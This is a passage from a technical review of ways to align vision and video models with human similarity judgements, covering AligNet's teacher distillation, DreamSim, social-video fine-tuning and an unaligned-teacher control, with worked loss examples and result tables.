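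In 2022, Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore split the objects themselves into two groups and tested W only on triplets made up entirely of held-out objects. If two thirds of the objects are used for training and one third for testing, about 30% of random triplets fall entirely in the training group and 4% entirely in the test group. The other two thirds of the triplets mix objects from both groups and must be discarded. Out of 4.7 million answers, that leaves about 1.4 million for fitting and 174,000 for testing. Avitan and Golan repeat the procedure over three separate groups of pictures, so that every picture appears in the test set.

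If researchers fit VICE to all the objects, the soft labels used for training contain some information about the test answers, because the lizard's numbers depend partly on triplets that contain held-out objects. The effect is probably small, because the teacher never processes the held-out pictures during fitting. For a strict test, researchers would fit VICE to the training objects only.

### The AligNet teacher

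The AligNet team chose SigLIP-So400m, a version of SigLIP with an optimised architecture and a size between those of two standard large Vision Transformers. They chose it because their 2022 study had found that image–text models agreed better with people than ImageNet classifiers did, and because SigLIP was the best image–text model on standard vision benchmarks when they wrote the paper. The model's original agreement with people was 44.24%, well below DINOv2's, and was not a reason for the choice.

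After the fit it reached 61.7% on the THINGS test data. This covers 78% of the distance to the noise ceiling of 66.67% that the paper uses. The same kind of fit gave very different results on other frozen models:

| Frozen model | THINGS before fitting (%) | THINGS after fitting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L (larger classifier) | 34.84 | 44.40 |
| ViT-B (classifier) | 34.92 | 45.47 |
| DINOv2 (unlabelled images) | 51.24 | 60.51 |
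| CapPa (image captioning) | 40.58 | 61.04 |
| SigLIP ViT-B (images and captions) | 43.20 | 61.53 |
| SigLIP-So400m (teacher) | 44.24 | 61.70 |

A model's score before fitting is therefore a poor predictor of how good a teacher it will be. CapPa's lead over ViT-B grew from less than 6 points before fitting to more than 15 points after. Models trained with text seem to contain most of the information needed to predict people's choices, but their raw similarities don't reflect this. The choice among these models made little difference on THINGS, where the much smaller SigLIP ViT-B came within 0.2 points of the teacher. A high score after such a flexible fit may not mean that a model is human-like.

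The fit also carried over to other people and another task. The correlation between the teacher's similarities and people's rose from 0.226 to 0.723 on the screen arrangements collected by Cichy and colleagues, and from 0.267 to 0.638 on those collected by King and colleagues. These gains can't have come just from learning a quirk of the odd-one-out task.

On Levels, the improvement depended on the type of triplet. The teacher's agreement with the majority answer rose from 50.24% to 68.03% when the three pictures came from different categories, and from 90.42% to 93.11% when two came from the same category. When all three came from one category, it rose only from 57.27% to 58.86%, about 7 points below the human figure. For some other models, the fit reduced agreement on these fine-grained judgements despite the identity penalty, as with the small classifier ViT-S, which fell from 51.30% to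 43.41%.

One would expect this pattern from the random triplets in THINGS. When the teacher labels a triplet of dogs, its label probably depends much more on SigLIP's original training than on any human judgement.

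## Labelling new images and training the student

A fitted teacher can label new triplets without human judgements, but researchers still have to choose which images to compare. AligNet uses images from ImageNet's training set, whose 1,281,167 photographs form about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ possible triplets. The main experiments use ten million of these.

### Choosing and labelling ten million triplets

Muttenthaler and colleagues run every photograph through the teacher, which gives 1,152 numbers for each, and then cluster the photographs with k-means. This method starts with k centres, assigns each photograph to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its photographs, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The team chose k with the elbow criterion, stopping at the value where adding more clusters begins to bring photographs only slightly closer to their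 centres.

In cluster-boundary sampling, the team forms each triplet by drawing two photographs at random from one cluster and a third from another. This could produce the lizard triplet if the lizard and the dog are both in a broad animal cluster and the leaf is in a plant cluster.

The teacher's three probabilities then serve as the triplet's pseudolabel. For the lizard triplet, the fitted toy model gives 0.16 for lizard and leaf, 0.74 for lizard and dog, and 0.10 for dog and leaf.

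Labelling takes little compute because the teacher processes each photograph only once. Ten million triplets then require 30 million dot products, a modest calculation for a single computer. Each photograph appears in about 23 triplets on average.

### What the sampling teaches by itself

The team compared cluster-boundary sampling with two alternatives. Random sampling draws three photographs from the whole collection, much as THINGS did with its objects. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of about equal size, so only 0.3% of random triplets, or about 30,000 in ten million, contain two photographs from the same class. Class-boundary sampling ensures that every triplet has such a pair by drawing two photographs from one class and one from another.

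The team compared the three schemes by one-shot accuracy, which measures how well a simple classifier on the student's representations recognises categories after seeing one labelled example of each. Students trained on random triplets did consistently and substantially worse than those trained on cluster-boundary triplets, probably because random triplets rarely contain a close pair, so their labels give little information about which pictures belong together. Class-boundary sampling did about as well as cluster-boundary sampling, so researchers can use clusters when an image collection has no class labels.

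Cluster-boundary sampling also conveys the teacher's categories to the student, independently of the teacher's triplet labels. If the team discarded the probabilities and simply marked the photograph from the other cluster as the odd one out, training would still pull photographs from the same cluster together and push different clusters apart. The probabilities add detail, such as how strongly two photographs belong together and which of them is closer to the third.

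Coarse grouping alone may produce much of the alignment with human judgements. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta (2026) trained hundreds of networks on classification tasks with very few categories, sometimes only eight. These networks agreed with human similarity judgements better than every other model in the comparison, including leading large-scale vision models. They learned from category labels instead of triplets, so the result doesn't show how much of AligNet's effect comes from its clusters, but it makes a large share plausible. A direct test would combine the fitted teacher's clusters with the unfitted model's probabilities, and vice versa.

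Cluster-boundary sampling never draws all three photographs in a triplet from the same cluster, so no label directly ranks the members of a cluster by similarity. Some fine-grained comparisons still occur, because ImageNet has so many dog photographs that they probably fill several clusters. If dogs filled a tenth of the clusters, about 1 triplet in 100 would contain only dogs, or about 100,000 in all.

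### The student's loss

The student is an existing vision model such as ViT-B or DINOv2. Fine-tuning can change all of its weights, 87 million of them in ViT-B, to bring its probabilities for each triplet closer to the teacher's. The loss is

L = (1/B) Σ Σ p (log p − log q) + λ ‖θ − θ*‖².

The first part is the same KL divergence that the team used to fit the teacher, except that p now stands for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's. B is the number of triplets in a training batch. In the second part, θ contains all the student's weights, θ* contains their values before fine-tuning, and λ sets how strongly the student is penalised for moving away from θ*.

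The first part depends only on the probabilities, so the student doesn't have to reproduce the teacher's 1,152 numbers. ViT-B produces only 768 numbers per picture, and its points can be arranged in any way that gives the right differences between similarities.

Before applying the softmax, the team divides each model's similarities by a temperature, which is 1 for the teacher and 100 for the student. They found 100 by trying different settings. The student probably needs a high temperature because its dot products are much larger than the teacher's.

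Suppose the student's numbers are ten times those of the unfitted toy model, so the lizard is (20, 10), the dog (2, 6) and the leaf (10, 0). The dot products are then a hundred times larger, at 200 for lizard and leaf, 100 for lizard and dog, and 20 for dog and leaf. Dividing them by 100 gives 2.0, 1.0 and 0.2, the same values as in the unfitted toy model, so the probabilities are also the same.

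| | Lizard–leaf | Lizard–dog | Dog–leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's similarity | 200 | 100 | 20 |
| Student's probability (q) | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Teacher's probability (p) | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Gradient, (q − p) / 100 | +0.0049 | −0.0050 | +0.0001 |

The gradient is the rate at which the loss rises as a similarity rises, and training moves each similarity in the direction opposite to its gradient. The similarities therefore shift the same way as in the teacher's fit. In the lizard's representation, the surface number falls and the animal number rises. The loss for this triplet starts at 0.60 and would reach zero at similarities of about 50, 204 and 5.

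Without the temperature, the student's probability for lizard and leaf would be almost exactly 1, and its probability for lizard and dog about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The loss would be about 91, and the gradients would be 0.84, −0.74 and −0.10. Training would still push the first two similarities in the right direction, but the gradients would be practically the same whether lizard and leaf led by 100 or by 20. They would not reflect the size of the error until the lead had shrunk to a few units. To match the teacher, the student would have to bring all three similarities, which started up to 180 apart, within about 2 of each other, and this would flatten most of the structure from pretraining. If the temperature were too high, such as 10,000, all three probabilities would be close to one third, and the student would need enormous similarities to match the teacher.

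Muttenthaler and colleagues call the second part of the loss "weight decay to initialization". It pulls every weight towards its pretrained value, much as the identity penalty keeps the teacher's W close to a simple rescaling. A weight that moves from 0.30 to 0.25 adds 0.0025λ to the loss. The penalty is meant to preserve the student's existing fine-grained structure, but it measures changes in weights, not in similarities between pictures. A small change to an influential weight can alter many of those similarities, so the penalty protects local structure less directly than gLocal's second loss does.

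### What changes when all the weights can move

Unlike a linear fit, training all the weights can change which features the network computes. The table compares the two approaches on Levels by the percentage of triplets on which a model matched the majority answer. "Linear fit" means fitting a W directly to the model, as the team did for the teacher.

| | Three categories: original | Linear fit | AligNet student | One category: original | Linear fit | AligNet student |
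|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (small classifier) | 40.08 | 46.29 | 67.09 | 51.30 | 43.41 | 58.93 |
| ViT-B (classifier) | 36.10 | 40.96 | 67.72 | 46.04 | 42.66 | 60.02 |
| ViT-L (larger classifier) | 35.45 | 41.84 | 68.60 | 40.75 | 39.34 | 59.51 |
| CapPa (image captioning) | 42.99 | 66.73 | 66.06 | 49.36 | 53.07 | 60.21 |
| DINOv1 (unlabelled images) | 52.44 | 57.82 | 65.70 | 62.92 | 60.91 | 62.92 |
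| DINOv2 (unlabelled images) | 57.38 | 66.09 | 68.56 | 57.72 | 55.72 | 62.24 |
| SigLIP ViT-B (images and captions) | 46.88 | 68.17 | 68.47 | 53.44 | 57.71 | 60.94 |

On broad categories, full training improves the three classifiers by more than 20 points over the linear fit. It makes almost no difference for SigLIP ViT-B and CapPa, because the linear fit already reaches the level of the trained students. Full training also beats the linear fit on ratings. On the ratings that Peterson and colleagues collected for pictures from many categories, the ViT-B classifier's correlation with people rose from 0.092 to 0.278 with a linear fit and to 0.702 with AligNet. The classifiers' gains on Levels therefore don't depend on the triplet format.

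The results for triplets from one category are harder to explain. Every student beat the teacher's 58.86%, ViT-S only barely, although the THINGS answers and the sampling provide little information about such triplets. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that people's broad judgements combine with the teacher's local structure to give a better space overall. Some of the gain may not come from human judgements, since distilling a strong but unfitted teacher can also improve these scores. DINOv1, which was already the best at this level, didn't improve.

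The soft labels also seem to have affected the students' confidence. The team measured how evenly each model spread its probabilities over the three pairs and compared this with how long people took to answer. For triplets from three categories, the correlation was between −0.014 and 0.184 for the original models and between 0.479 and 0.506 for the students. The students' probabilities tend to be more even on triplets that people find hard.

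### More images, more triplets and larger students

To see how much data the method needs, the team varied the number of ImageNet photographs over three orders of magnitude and the number of triplets over four. One-shot accuracy rose only slightly with more photographs. It depended more on the number of triplets, but the gains levelled off by ten million. The team reports that using a hundredth of the photographs or of the triplets would keep most of the benefit.

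At the rate paid for Levels, people could answer 100,000 triplets, a hundredth of the total, once each for about £2,600, so volume may matter less than the size of AligNet suggests. However, the ablation measured one-shot accuracy, and agreement with people might need more labels.

Larger students gained more. Average accuracy after ten examples per category rose by 2.4 points for ViT-S (22 million weights), 6.3 for ViT-B and 8.3 for ViT-L (305 million). Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that larger models can learn the new global structure more easily. But on Levels, much of the difference comes from ViT-L's lower starting accuracy. On broad categories, ViT-L gained 33 points and ViT-S gained 27, but ViT-L started almost 5 points lower and finished only 1.5 points higher. All three models are ImageNet classifiers, so the trend may not hold for other kinds of student.

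The team also trained a ViT-B from random weights on AligNet alone, for a million steps of 1,024 triplets each, or about a hundred passes through ten million triplets. The best temperature in the search over settings was 1,000. The model's similarity judgements matched people's on THINGS almost as well as those of the pretrained students, but its one-shot accuracy on ImageNet was only about 27%, compared with 56% for SigLIP ViT-B. The pseudolabels can therefore teach most of the structure that THINGS measures, but are no substitute for the detail that a model learns in pretraining.

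### How the representations moved

The team measured the distance between the representations of the two photographs in pairs from ImageNet, before and after fine-tuning. They sorted the pairs using WordNet, the hierarchy of word meanings that ImageNet uses for its classes, which has narrow (subordinate) categories such as golden retriever, basic ones such as dog, and broad (superordinate) ones such as animal. Representations tend to grow in scale during training, so the team expressed each change relative to the changes in other pairs, in standard deviations. The figures below are the average changes implied by the team's regressions, with example pairs from Lampinen and Greff. A negative number means that the two pictures moved closer together relative to other pairs.

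| Relation between the two pictures | SigLIP ViT-B | ViT-B | DINOv1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same subordinate category (two golden retrievers) | −2.25 | −1.73 | −2.19 |
| Same basic category (poodle and golden retriever) | −1.99 | −1.51 | −1.89 |
| Same superordinate category (owl and poodle) | −0.62 | −0.75 | −0.43 |
| Different superordinate categories (owl and truck) | +0.47 | +0.40 | +0.41 |

The changes follow the hierarchy at every level, but their size varies between levels. Dogs of different breeds moved closer together almost as much as dogs of the same breed, while an owl and a poodle did so far less. Fine-tuning mostly pulls each basic category together and pushes the broad categories apart, and does comparatively little to distinguish breeds. In ViT-B, lizards moved away from plants and fruits and towards other animals. Living things in general moved closer together, non-living things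 did so less, and the two groups moved apart.

The loss uses only the final representation, but in ViT-B the earlier layers changed in generally the same directions. The changes were larger towards the end of the network.

The Max Planck Society says that the networks acquired this hierarchy without explicit hierarchical training. This is true in that nobody gave the students WordNet's categories, but every triplet contained two photographs from one of the teacher's clusters and one from another, so training directly rewarded at least one level of grouping. The finer gradation must come from elsewhere, most likely from the teacher's probabilities, which can place an owl closer to a poodle than to a truck even when all three are in different clusters.

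The students also became much more similar to each other. The directions along which pictures varied most had little in common across the original models. After fine-tuning, the models all broadly separated animals and food from furniture, clothing and musical instruments. Muttenthaler and colleagues attribute this convergence to the human hierarchy.

Some independent evidence links the structure that vision models share to human similarity judgements. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) used 50 dimensions to describe the image similarities in each of 162 vision models, and measured how often each dimension recurred in other models. People found no clear pattern in 78% of the least widely shared dimensions but in only 4% of the most widely shared ones, which mostly grouped pictures by meaning or by both meaning and appearance.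 Models with more of the shared dimensions also predicted human similarity judgements better. However, AligNet's students all learned from the same teacher and would probably have become more alike whatever that teacher's similarities were. Their convergence is therefore weak evidence that the structure they share is human.

### What the teacher adds and what it costs

A teacher model fitted to a few million human answers about 1,854 photographs can label any collection of images. Its labels also include probabilities. To estimate a probability of 0.74 to within ten percentage points from human answers alone, researchers would need to ask about 75 people for each triplet.

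When a better vision model appears, researchers can reuse the same judgements. They only have to fit a new W and repeat the labelling. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest the largest version of SigLIP2, SigLIP's successor, as a stronger teacher. They have also published the AligNet dataset, so others can train students without running the teacher.

The drawback is that the teacher has to extrapolate every label outside the judged photographs. Levels allows a partial check, because it uses ImageNet photographs. Its class-boundary triplets are the closest match to AligNet's, and on these, fitting raised the teacher's agreement with the majority only from 90.42% to 93.11%. Fitting therefore changed the teacher's choice of odd one out in at most about one in six of these triplets. It may matter more for AligNet's triplets, because the paper describes AligNet's clusters as superordinate categories,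 which are probably broader than ImageNet's classes. But for many triplets, the human answers probably affected the teacher's probabilities without changing its choice of odd one out.

The pseudolabels do not show where the teacher extrapolates poorly. VICE stores a spread for every value, but the teacher has a single fitted W and computes probabilities the same way for an X-ray as for a dog, even though THINGS may contain nothing like the X-ray. If the teacher gives the wrong pair a probability of 0.95, the loss pushes the student towards that answer as strongly as towards a correct one.

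## Training on the judgements without a teacher

Researchers can avoid a teacher's mistakes by fine-tuning a model directly on people's similarity judgements. The training set is then limited to the examples people have judged, while the model may have a hundred million weights to adjust. The image-similarity model DreamSim and a more recent project on video both deal with this by training only a small part of the model.

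### DreamSim

Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) built *DreamSim* to measure how alike two pictures look to people. Older measures compare pixels or small patches, and THINGS mostly compares categories. The team wanted *DreamSim* to cover what lies in between, such as pose, perspective, layout and the number of objects. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make pictures of the same kind of thing that differ in these details. Three pictures from one prompt, such as "An image of a dog", served as a reference and two variants.

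The team started with 100,000 of these triplets and asked people which variant was more similar to the reference. Each triplet got one answer per round for up to ten rounds, but the team dropped it as soon as two people disagreed. The final dataset, NIGHTS, contains the 20,019 triplets that had at least six answers, all the same. At one cent per answer, the collection cost $4,780, and more than half of the answers were for triplets that the team discarded.

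This filter mostly leaves clear cases. If 72% of people preferred one variant, seven people would all agree only about 10% of the time. A model trained on NIGHTS therefore can't learn how much people disagree, unlike AligNet's students, which learn this from soft labels. Its accuracy on NIGHTS also isn't comparable with scores on THINGS, where disagreement limits any model to about 67%.

The loss compares two cosine distances, from the reference to the variant people chose and from the reference to the other one:

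L = max(0, 0.05 − (d_other − d_chosen)).

Suppose people choose variant A, but the model puts A at a distance of 0.30 and B at 0.28. The loss is then 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07. It reaches zero once B is at least 0.05 further away than A, and the triplet then has no effect on training.

Fu and colleagues trained the models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and adds the product of two thin matrices to some of the weight matrices. For a 768 × 768 weight matrix, LoRA at rank 16 trains 2 × 768 × 16 = 24,576 weights instead of 589,824. Training about 0.67% of each model's parameters this way gave better results than training all of them or adding a small network on top of the frozen model. The table gives the percentage of held-out triplets on which each model agreed with people. Guessing would give 50%.

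| | Original | Small extra network | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (images and captions) | 83.1 | 87.3 | 93.9 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 (images and captions) | 87.6 | 89.9 | 95.5 |
| DINO ViT-B/16 (unlabelled images) | 90.1 | 91.2 | 94.6 |
| All three kinds combined (DreamSim, with LoRA) | 90.8 | 93.4 | 96.2 |

Five training runs of the combined model scored between 95.1% and 96.3%, so its lead over OpenCLIP alone may just reflect variation between runs. The held-out test is stricter than it would be on THINGS, because every NIGHTS triplet has its own three pictures, so none of the test pictures appear in the training set. But they come from the same generator and the same kinds of prompt as the training pictures.

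DreamSim also works on pictures from other sources. People saw the closest matches that five measures found in a collection of sketches, cartoons and other renditions, and preferred DreamSim's 36.8% of the time, OpenCLIP's 28.7% and DINO's 19.5%.

Training on NIGHTS lowered the models' agreement with people on THINGS. This probably reflects how Fu and colleagues built the triplets more than how people judge in general, because the pictures in a NIGHTS triplet always come from the same category, so people could not choose by category. Fu and colleagues instead take the result as a sign that people's automatic judgements rely more on appearance than on category.

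### Social judgements of video

In *Aligning Video Models with Human Social Judgments via Behavior-Guided Fine-Tuning*, Garcia and Isik (2025) trained models on judgements of what people are doing. They collected 49,484 odd-one-out answers from 245 participants, using 250 three-second clips of everyday activities such as crying, cooking and dancing. Participants were told to "focus on what the people are doing".

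The researchers chose triplets so that every pair of clips appeared at least once, rather than drawing triplets at random. The 250 clips form 31,125 pairs and each triplet covers three, so covering every pair takes at least 10,375 triplets. A program that repeatedly picked the triplet with the most pairs not yet covered needed 10,780.

The researchers used 200 clips for training and 50 for testing. This split leaves 24,096 answers that involve only training clips and 368 that involve only test clips. The other half of the answers presumably mix the two groups and are lost, as also happens when the objects in THINGS are split.

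The training objective has two parts. The triplet loss takes one of the two clips that a person kept together as the anchor i, the other as j, and the odd one out as k:

L_triplet = max(0, d(i, j) − d(i, k) + 0.2).

Here d is the cosine distance. This is the same kind of loss as DreamSim's, with a larger margin. The second part compares many distances at once:

L_matrix = −corr(d, d_human).

The loss is the negative correlation between the model's distances and human distances, which are based on how often people kept each pair of clips together. This comparison is called representational similarity analysis (RSA), and researchers normally use it to evaluate a finished model. Garcia and Isik apply it six times in each pass through the data, each time to 24 randomly chosen clips.

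The two parts can conflict. Suppose, for example, that someone groups a clip of two friends hugging with one of a mother soothing a baby, and rejects a clip of two men boxing.

| | Hugging–soothing | Hugging–boxing | Soothing–boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's distance | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Model's distance | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

The correlation between the rows is 0.998, so L_matrix is almost at its minimum of −1. But the boxing clip is only 0.04 further from the hugging clip than the soothing clip is. With hugging as the anchor, the triplet loss is 0.10 − 0.14 + 0.2 = 0.16, and training on this loss would push the boxing clip further away. Once the difference between the two distances exceeds the 0.2 margin, the triplet loss stays at zero however large the difference is, but the correlation still depends on its size.

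The combined loss is

L = 0.7 L_triplet + β L_matrix,

where β rises from 0.3 to 0.7 during training and the second term counts only at the six scheduled steps. Again, LoRA kept most of the model frozen. For TimeSformer, a video model trained to classify actions, it changed 1.9 million of 123 million weights.

The 2025 version of the paper centres on TimeSformer. In a 2026 revision, Garcia and Isik add several models, including V-JEPA 2, which learned from unlabelled video. The table gives the explained variance (the squared rank correlation between a model's similarities and people's) on the test clips.

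| | Before | After training on human answers |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 ViT-L | 0.087 | 0.172 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 ViT-B | 0.058 | 0.165 |
| TimeSformer | 0.102 | 0.162 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (still frames) | 0.127 | 0.156 |
| VideoMAE | 0.087 | 0.124 |

For comparison, the best of 22 language models, a version of MPNet, reached 0.134 from one-sentence captions without training on the judgements. People had watched the clips and written the captions, so someone had already decided what mattered in each clip.

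The researchers also distilled MPNet into V-JEPA 2.1 to test whether the gain came only from learning what a language model already captures. This control reached 0.123, while the same model trained on human answers reached 0.165. They didn't run the control on the larger V-JEPA 2 that holds the top score, so the fair comparison is with 0.165 rather than the top score.

These differences are uncertain because the test set is small, with 368 answers spread over 1,225 pairs of test clips, or less than one answer per pair on average. The bootstrap interval for the tuned V-JEPA 2.1, a range estimated by resampling the data, runs from 0.109 to 0.216. The model's score before training (0.058) is well below this range, but the scores of the caption baseline and the distilled control fall within it. So training on the judgements helps, but the evidence that it beats language is much weaker.

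The same caution applies to the combined loss. With TimeSformer, it scored 0.162, while the triplet loss alone scored 0.157 with the same number of comparisons and the matrix loss alone scored 0.121. Most of the benefit seems to come from the triplets.

Garcia and Isik compare the scores with a ceiling of 0.213, and the best model reaches 81% of it. They calculated the ceiling by splitting people's answers into two halves, correlating the halves, correcting for the smaller number of answers in each, and squaring the resulting correlation of about 0.46. Both halves are noisy, but a model's similarities don't contain this noise. By the standard formula, a model that captured the average person perfectly could therefore explain about 0.46 of the variance. The best model may be much further from the limit than the paper suggests.

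To check that the models could still recognise actions after the similarity training, the researchers froze them and trained a linear classifier on UCF101, a standard set of videos in 101 action categories. TimeSformer scored 95.75% before the similarity training and 95.70% after it, while V-JEPA 2.1 rose from 78.17% to 80.31%. The researchers don't report this check for the larger V-JEPA 2.

V-JEPA 2.1 also improved on very different material, short animations of moving triangles. Its accuracy at classifying interactions as friendly, neutral or adversarial rose from 55% to 81%, close to the average agreement between people (about 83%). With 100 test animations, the interval around the new score runs from 72% to 87%. This result is better evidence than the similarity scores that the model learned something general about social interaction.

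### Language models

Language models may benefit less from this kind of training. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) reports that the representations of even small language models closely match people's judgements of word similarity, and that size isn't the main factor. Direct training has still been tried on text, with at least one entry to *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), a shared task on story similarity, tuning MPNet on triplets.

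One well-measured case uses ratings of single words rather than of similarity. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on people's ratings of how strongly each word relates to eleven senses and movements, such as touch, smell and hand movement. Two words count as similar if their ratings follow the same pattern, so people's ratings give one similarity matrix and the model's ratings give another.

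The rank correlation between the matrices rose from 0.192 to 0.724 for English words. Much of the learning carried over between languages, since a model trained on Dutch ratings reached 0.577 on the English words. Training on the same kind of knowledge in question-and-answer form helped far less. For the movement ratings, it raised the correlation only from 0.105 to 0.140, while training on the Dutch ratings raised it to 0.345. Neither training set included movement ratings. A model can apparently learn to answer one kind of question about people's experience without improving much on another.

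### Choosing between direct training and a teacher

AligNet, DreamSim and the video models differ in their judgements, students and tests, so their scores don't show which approach works better. They give some idea of what each approach needs.

Direct training can work with far fewer human answers. NIGHTS contains about 142,000 and the video models learned from 24,096, whereas THINGS has 4.7 million. The teacher approach may not need 4.7 million either, since the AligNet team did not vary the number of human answers, only the number of photographs and machine-made labels.

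Overfitting probably depends more on the number of different items than on the number of answers. Each THINGS photograph appears in more than 7,000 answers, while each NIGHTS picture appears in a single triplet. This may be why Lampinen and Greff describe overfitting when powerful models train directly on THINGS, while DreamSim, which was trained on NIGHTS, does well on new pictures. The number of trainable weights matters too. TimeSformer learned from only 200 clips and remained almost as good at action recognition, perhaps because LoRA left 98% of its weights unchanged.

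A student also takes on its teacher's structure, whether or not that structure came from people. The video model distilled from MPNet finished at 0.123, close to MPNet's own 0.134. Direct training removes the dependence on a teacher, but the model still relies on its pretraining wherever people's answers provide no guidance, and its pretraining may reflect human judgement no better than a teacher's labels do.

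A teacher can label millions of new inputs, so its student trains on a much wider range of pictures, which should reduce overfitting. A directly trained model has to generalise from the judged items alone. V-JEPA 2.1 did this successfully on the triangle animations, but DreamSim did not on THINGS, where the pictures differ in category, unlike those compared in its training judgements.

Training directly on the judgements is the better choice when researchers can collect them for the same kind of inputs and the same question that the finished model will handle, as with a measure of visual similarity or a search tool for social video. It is also simpler if researchers need only one model. A teacher makes more sense when the judgements cover few distinct items, the student has to remain useful for many tasks, and a frozen model already predicts people's judgements well after a linear fit.

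Researchers can also combine the two approaches. Garcia and Isik suggest using their tuned model to generate similarity labels for larger video collections, which would make it a teacher. It would be worth first collecting many more test answers, since the present 368 are too few to identify which kinds of clip the model gets wrong.

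## Measuring how much of the change comes from people

An AligNet student copies a teacher, a large image–text model that researchers have fitted to human answers. If the student then agrees better with people, the human answers may be the reason, but copying the teacher may also help by itself, because the teacher learned from far more pictures than an ImageNet classifier did, and from their captions.

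### The unaligned-teacher control

To separate the two effects, Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the distillation with the same teacher, SigLIP-So400m, but without the fitted transformation W. They call this control "distillation without alignment", or UnaligNet. It clusters photographs, samples triplets and trains students as AligNet does, but takes the clusters and probabilities from the unfitted model, so it uses no human odd-one-out answers.

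A student's total gain then splits into two parts:

AligNet − original = (control − original) + (AligNet − control).

On THINGS, ViT-B scores 34.92% originally, 47.47% after the control and 60.45% after AligNet. The control accounts for 12.55 points of the gain and the human answers for another 12.98, so about half the gain needs no similarity judgements. SigLIP ViT-B scores 43.20%, 46.44% and 62.54%, and 83% of its gain depends on the human answers. The table gives both parts of the gain, in percentage points, for THINGS and for two kinds of Levels triplet.

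| | THINGS: control | THINGS: human answers | Three categories: control | Three categories: human answers | One category: control | One category: human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (small classifier) | +10.69 | +9.47 | +18.74 | +8.27 | +7.50 | +0.13 |
| ViT-B (classifier) | +12.55 | +12.98 | +20.05 | +11.57 | +11.00 | +2.98 |
| ViT-L (larger classifier) | +14.46 | +11.45 | +22.30 | +10.85 | +16.72 | +2.04 |
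| CapPa (image captioning) | +6.39 | +15.14 | +10.56 | +12.51 | +7.79 | +3.06 |
| DINOv1 (unlabelled images) | +1.16 | +12.65 | +3.42 | +9.84 | −3.16 | +3.16 |
| DINOv2 (unlabelled images) | −1.75 | +12.64 | −8.01 | +19.19 | −2.41 | +6.93 |
| SigLIP ViT-B (images and captions) | +3.24 | +16.10 | +4.84 | +16.75 | +3.95 | +3.55 |

On THINGS, the human answers add between 9 and 16 points for every student. Their share of the change differs between students mostly because the control's effect varies. The three classifiers start close to chance and gain a lot from either teacher. DINOv2 starts at 51.24%, well above the unfitted teacher's 44.24%, and copying that teacher makes it worse. On broad categories, DINOv2 drops from 57.38% to 49.37%, slightly below the teacher's 50.24%. So for DINOv2, the human answers add more than its net gain.

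By contrast, when all three photographs come from one category, the classifiers' large gains with AligNet come mostly from SigLIP's structure and only a small part comes from human judgements. ViT-B goes from 46.04% to 57.04% with the control and to 60.02% with AligNet, so about four fifths of its gain needs no judgements. For ViT-S, practically none of the gain depends on them. Ratings of pictures within one category, which Peterson and colleagues collected, give a similar result. ViT-B's average correlation with people rises from 0.234 to 0.421 with the control and only to 0.449 with AligNet, while ViT-S does as well with the control (0.461) as with AligNet (0.459). The small contribution from judgements is to be expected, because the triplets in THINGS are random.

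But on THINGS, all seven control students finish above their unfitted teacher, between 46.44% and 49.97%, so they don't simply copy it. Cluster-boundary sampling may explain the difference, since students can learn broad groups from it alone, much like the coarse categories in Mehta's study.

### How far to trust the split

The control removes people's similarity judgements, so its gains show what a student can learn without odd-one-out answers. It doesn't remove all human influence, because SigLIP learned from captions, which record what their writers thought worth mentioning.

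The human share also depends on what the human answers are added to. The team's linear fits, made directly on each student, show the effect of the answers without distillation. For ViT-B on THINGS, the fit alone adds 10.55 points, somewhat less than the 12.98 that the answers add on top of the control. On triplets from one category, the fit alone lowers ViT-B's score by 3.38 points, while the same answers add 2.98 points through the teacher. People's broad judgements seem to help within a category only if the model already has good local structure.

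The team also fine-tuned DINOv1 and SigLIP ViT-B directly on the THINGS answers, using many settings. This almost always lowered one-shot accuracy on ImageNet. Even on THINGS, none of these models matched its AligNet counterpart. So the human answers account for much of the improvement in agreement, but only when they are used through the teacher.

Fitting W changes both which pairs the teacher rates as similar and how confident its probabilities are. The team chose a student temperature of 100 and apparently kept it for the control. If the unfitted teacher's probabilities were far too even or far too confident, its students would learn less from them, and some of the benefit attributed to the human answers would actually come from better scaling. A stricter control would first set the unfitted teacher's temperature to match people's consistency.

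### One-shot accuracy with the two teachers

For practical tasks, the human answers matter much less. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared the one-shot accuracy of AligNet and control students on 11 datasets. AligNet did better in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset, and the advantage was significant in an analysis of variance (p < 0.01). But the differences were much smaller than those between AligNet students and the original models. They conclude that the teacher and the distillation method produce most of the improvement in learning from few examples, and that the human answers add a small but consistent amount.

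The team does not report the control for its robustness tests, so those gains can't be divided in the same way. Instead, it argues indirectly from BREEDS, a set of four tests in which a classifier has to recognise, for example, dogs of breeds missing from its training data. SigLIP-So400m improved on all four when fine-tuned on AligNet, although its own fitted version had produced the labels. Some of the smaller students beat it on one of the tests. SigLIP-So400m had no stronger model to copy because it was its own teacher, so the team takes this as suggestive evidence that the human part of AligNet matters more here than the teacher part.

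This is a good argument against copying as the whole explanation. But it doesn't rule out the clusters as an explanation, because practice at separating broad groups of photographs could help SigLIP-So400m without human answers. Fine-tuning the model on labels from its unfitted version and testing it on BREEDS would show how much of the improvement remains.

### Where the two students disagree

The two kinds of training also move photographs in different directions. The table compares them for ViT-B, again in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean that the photographs moved closer together.

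| Relation between the two pictures | AligNet | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Same subordinate category (two golden retrievers) | −1.73 | +1.78 |
| Same basic category (poodle and golden retriever) | −1.51 | +1.45 |
| Same superordinate category (owl and poodle) | −0.75 | −0.83 |
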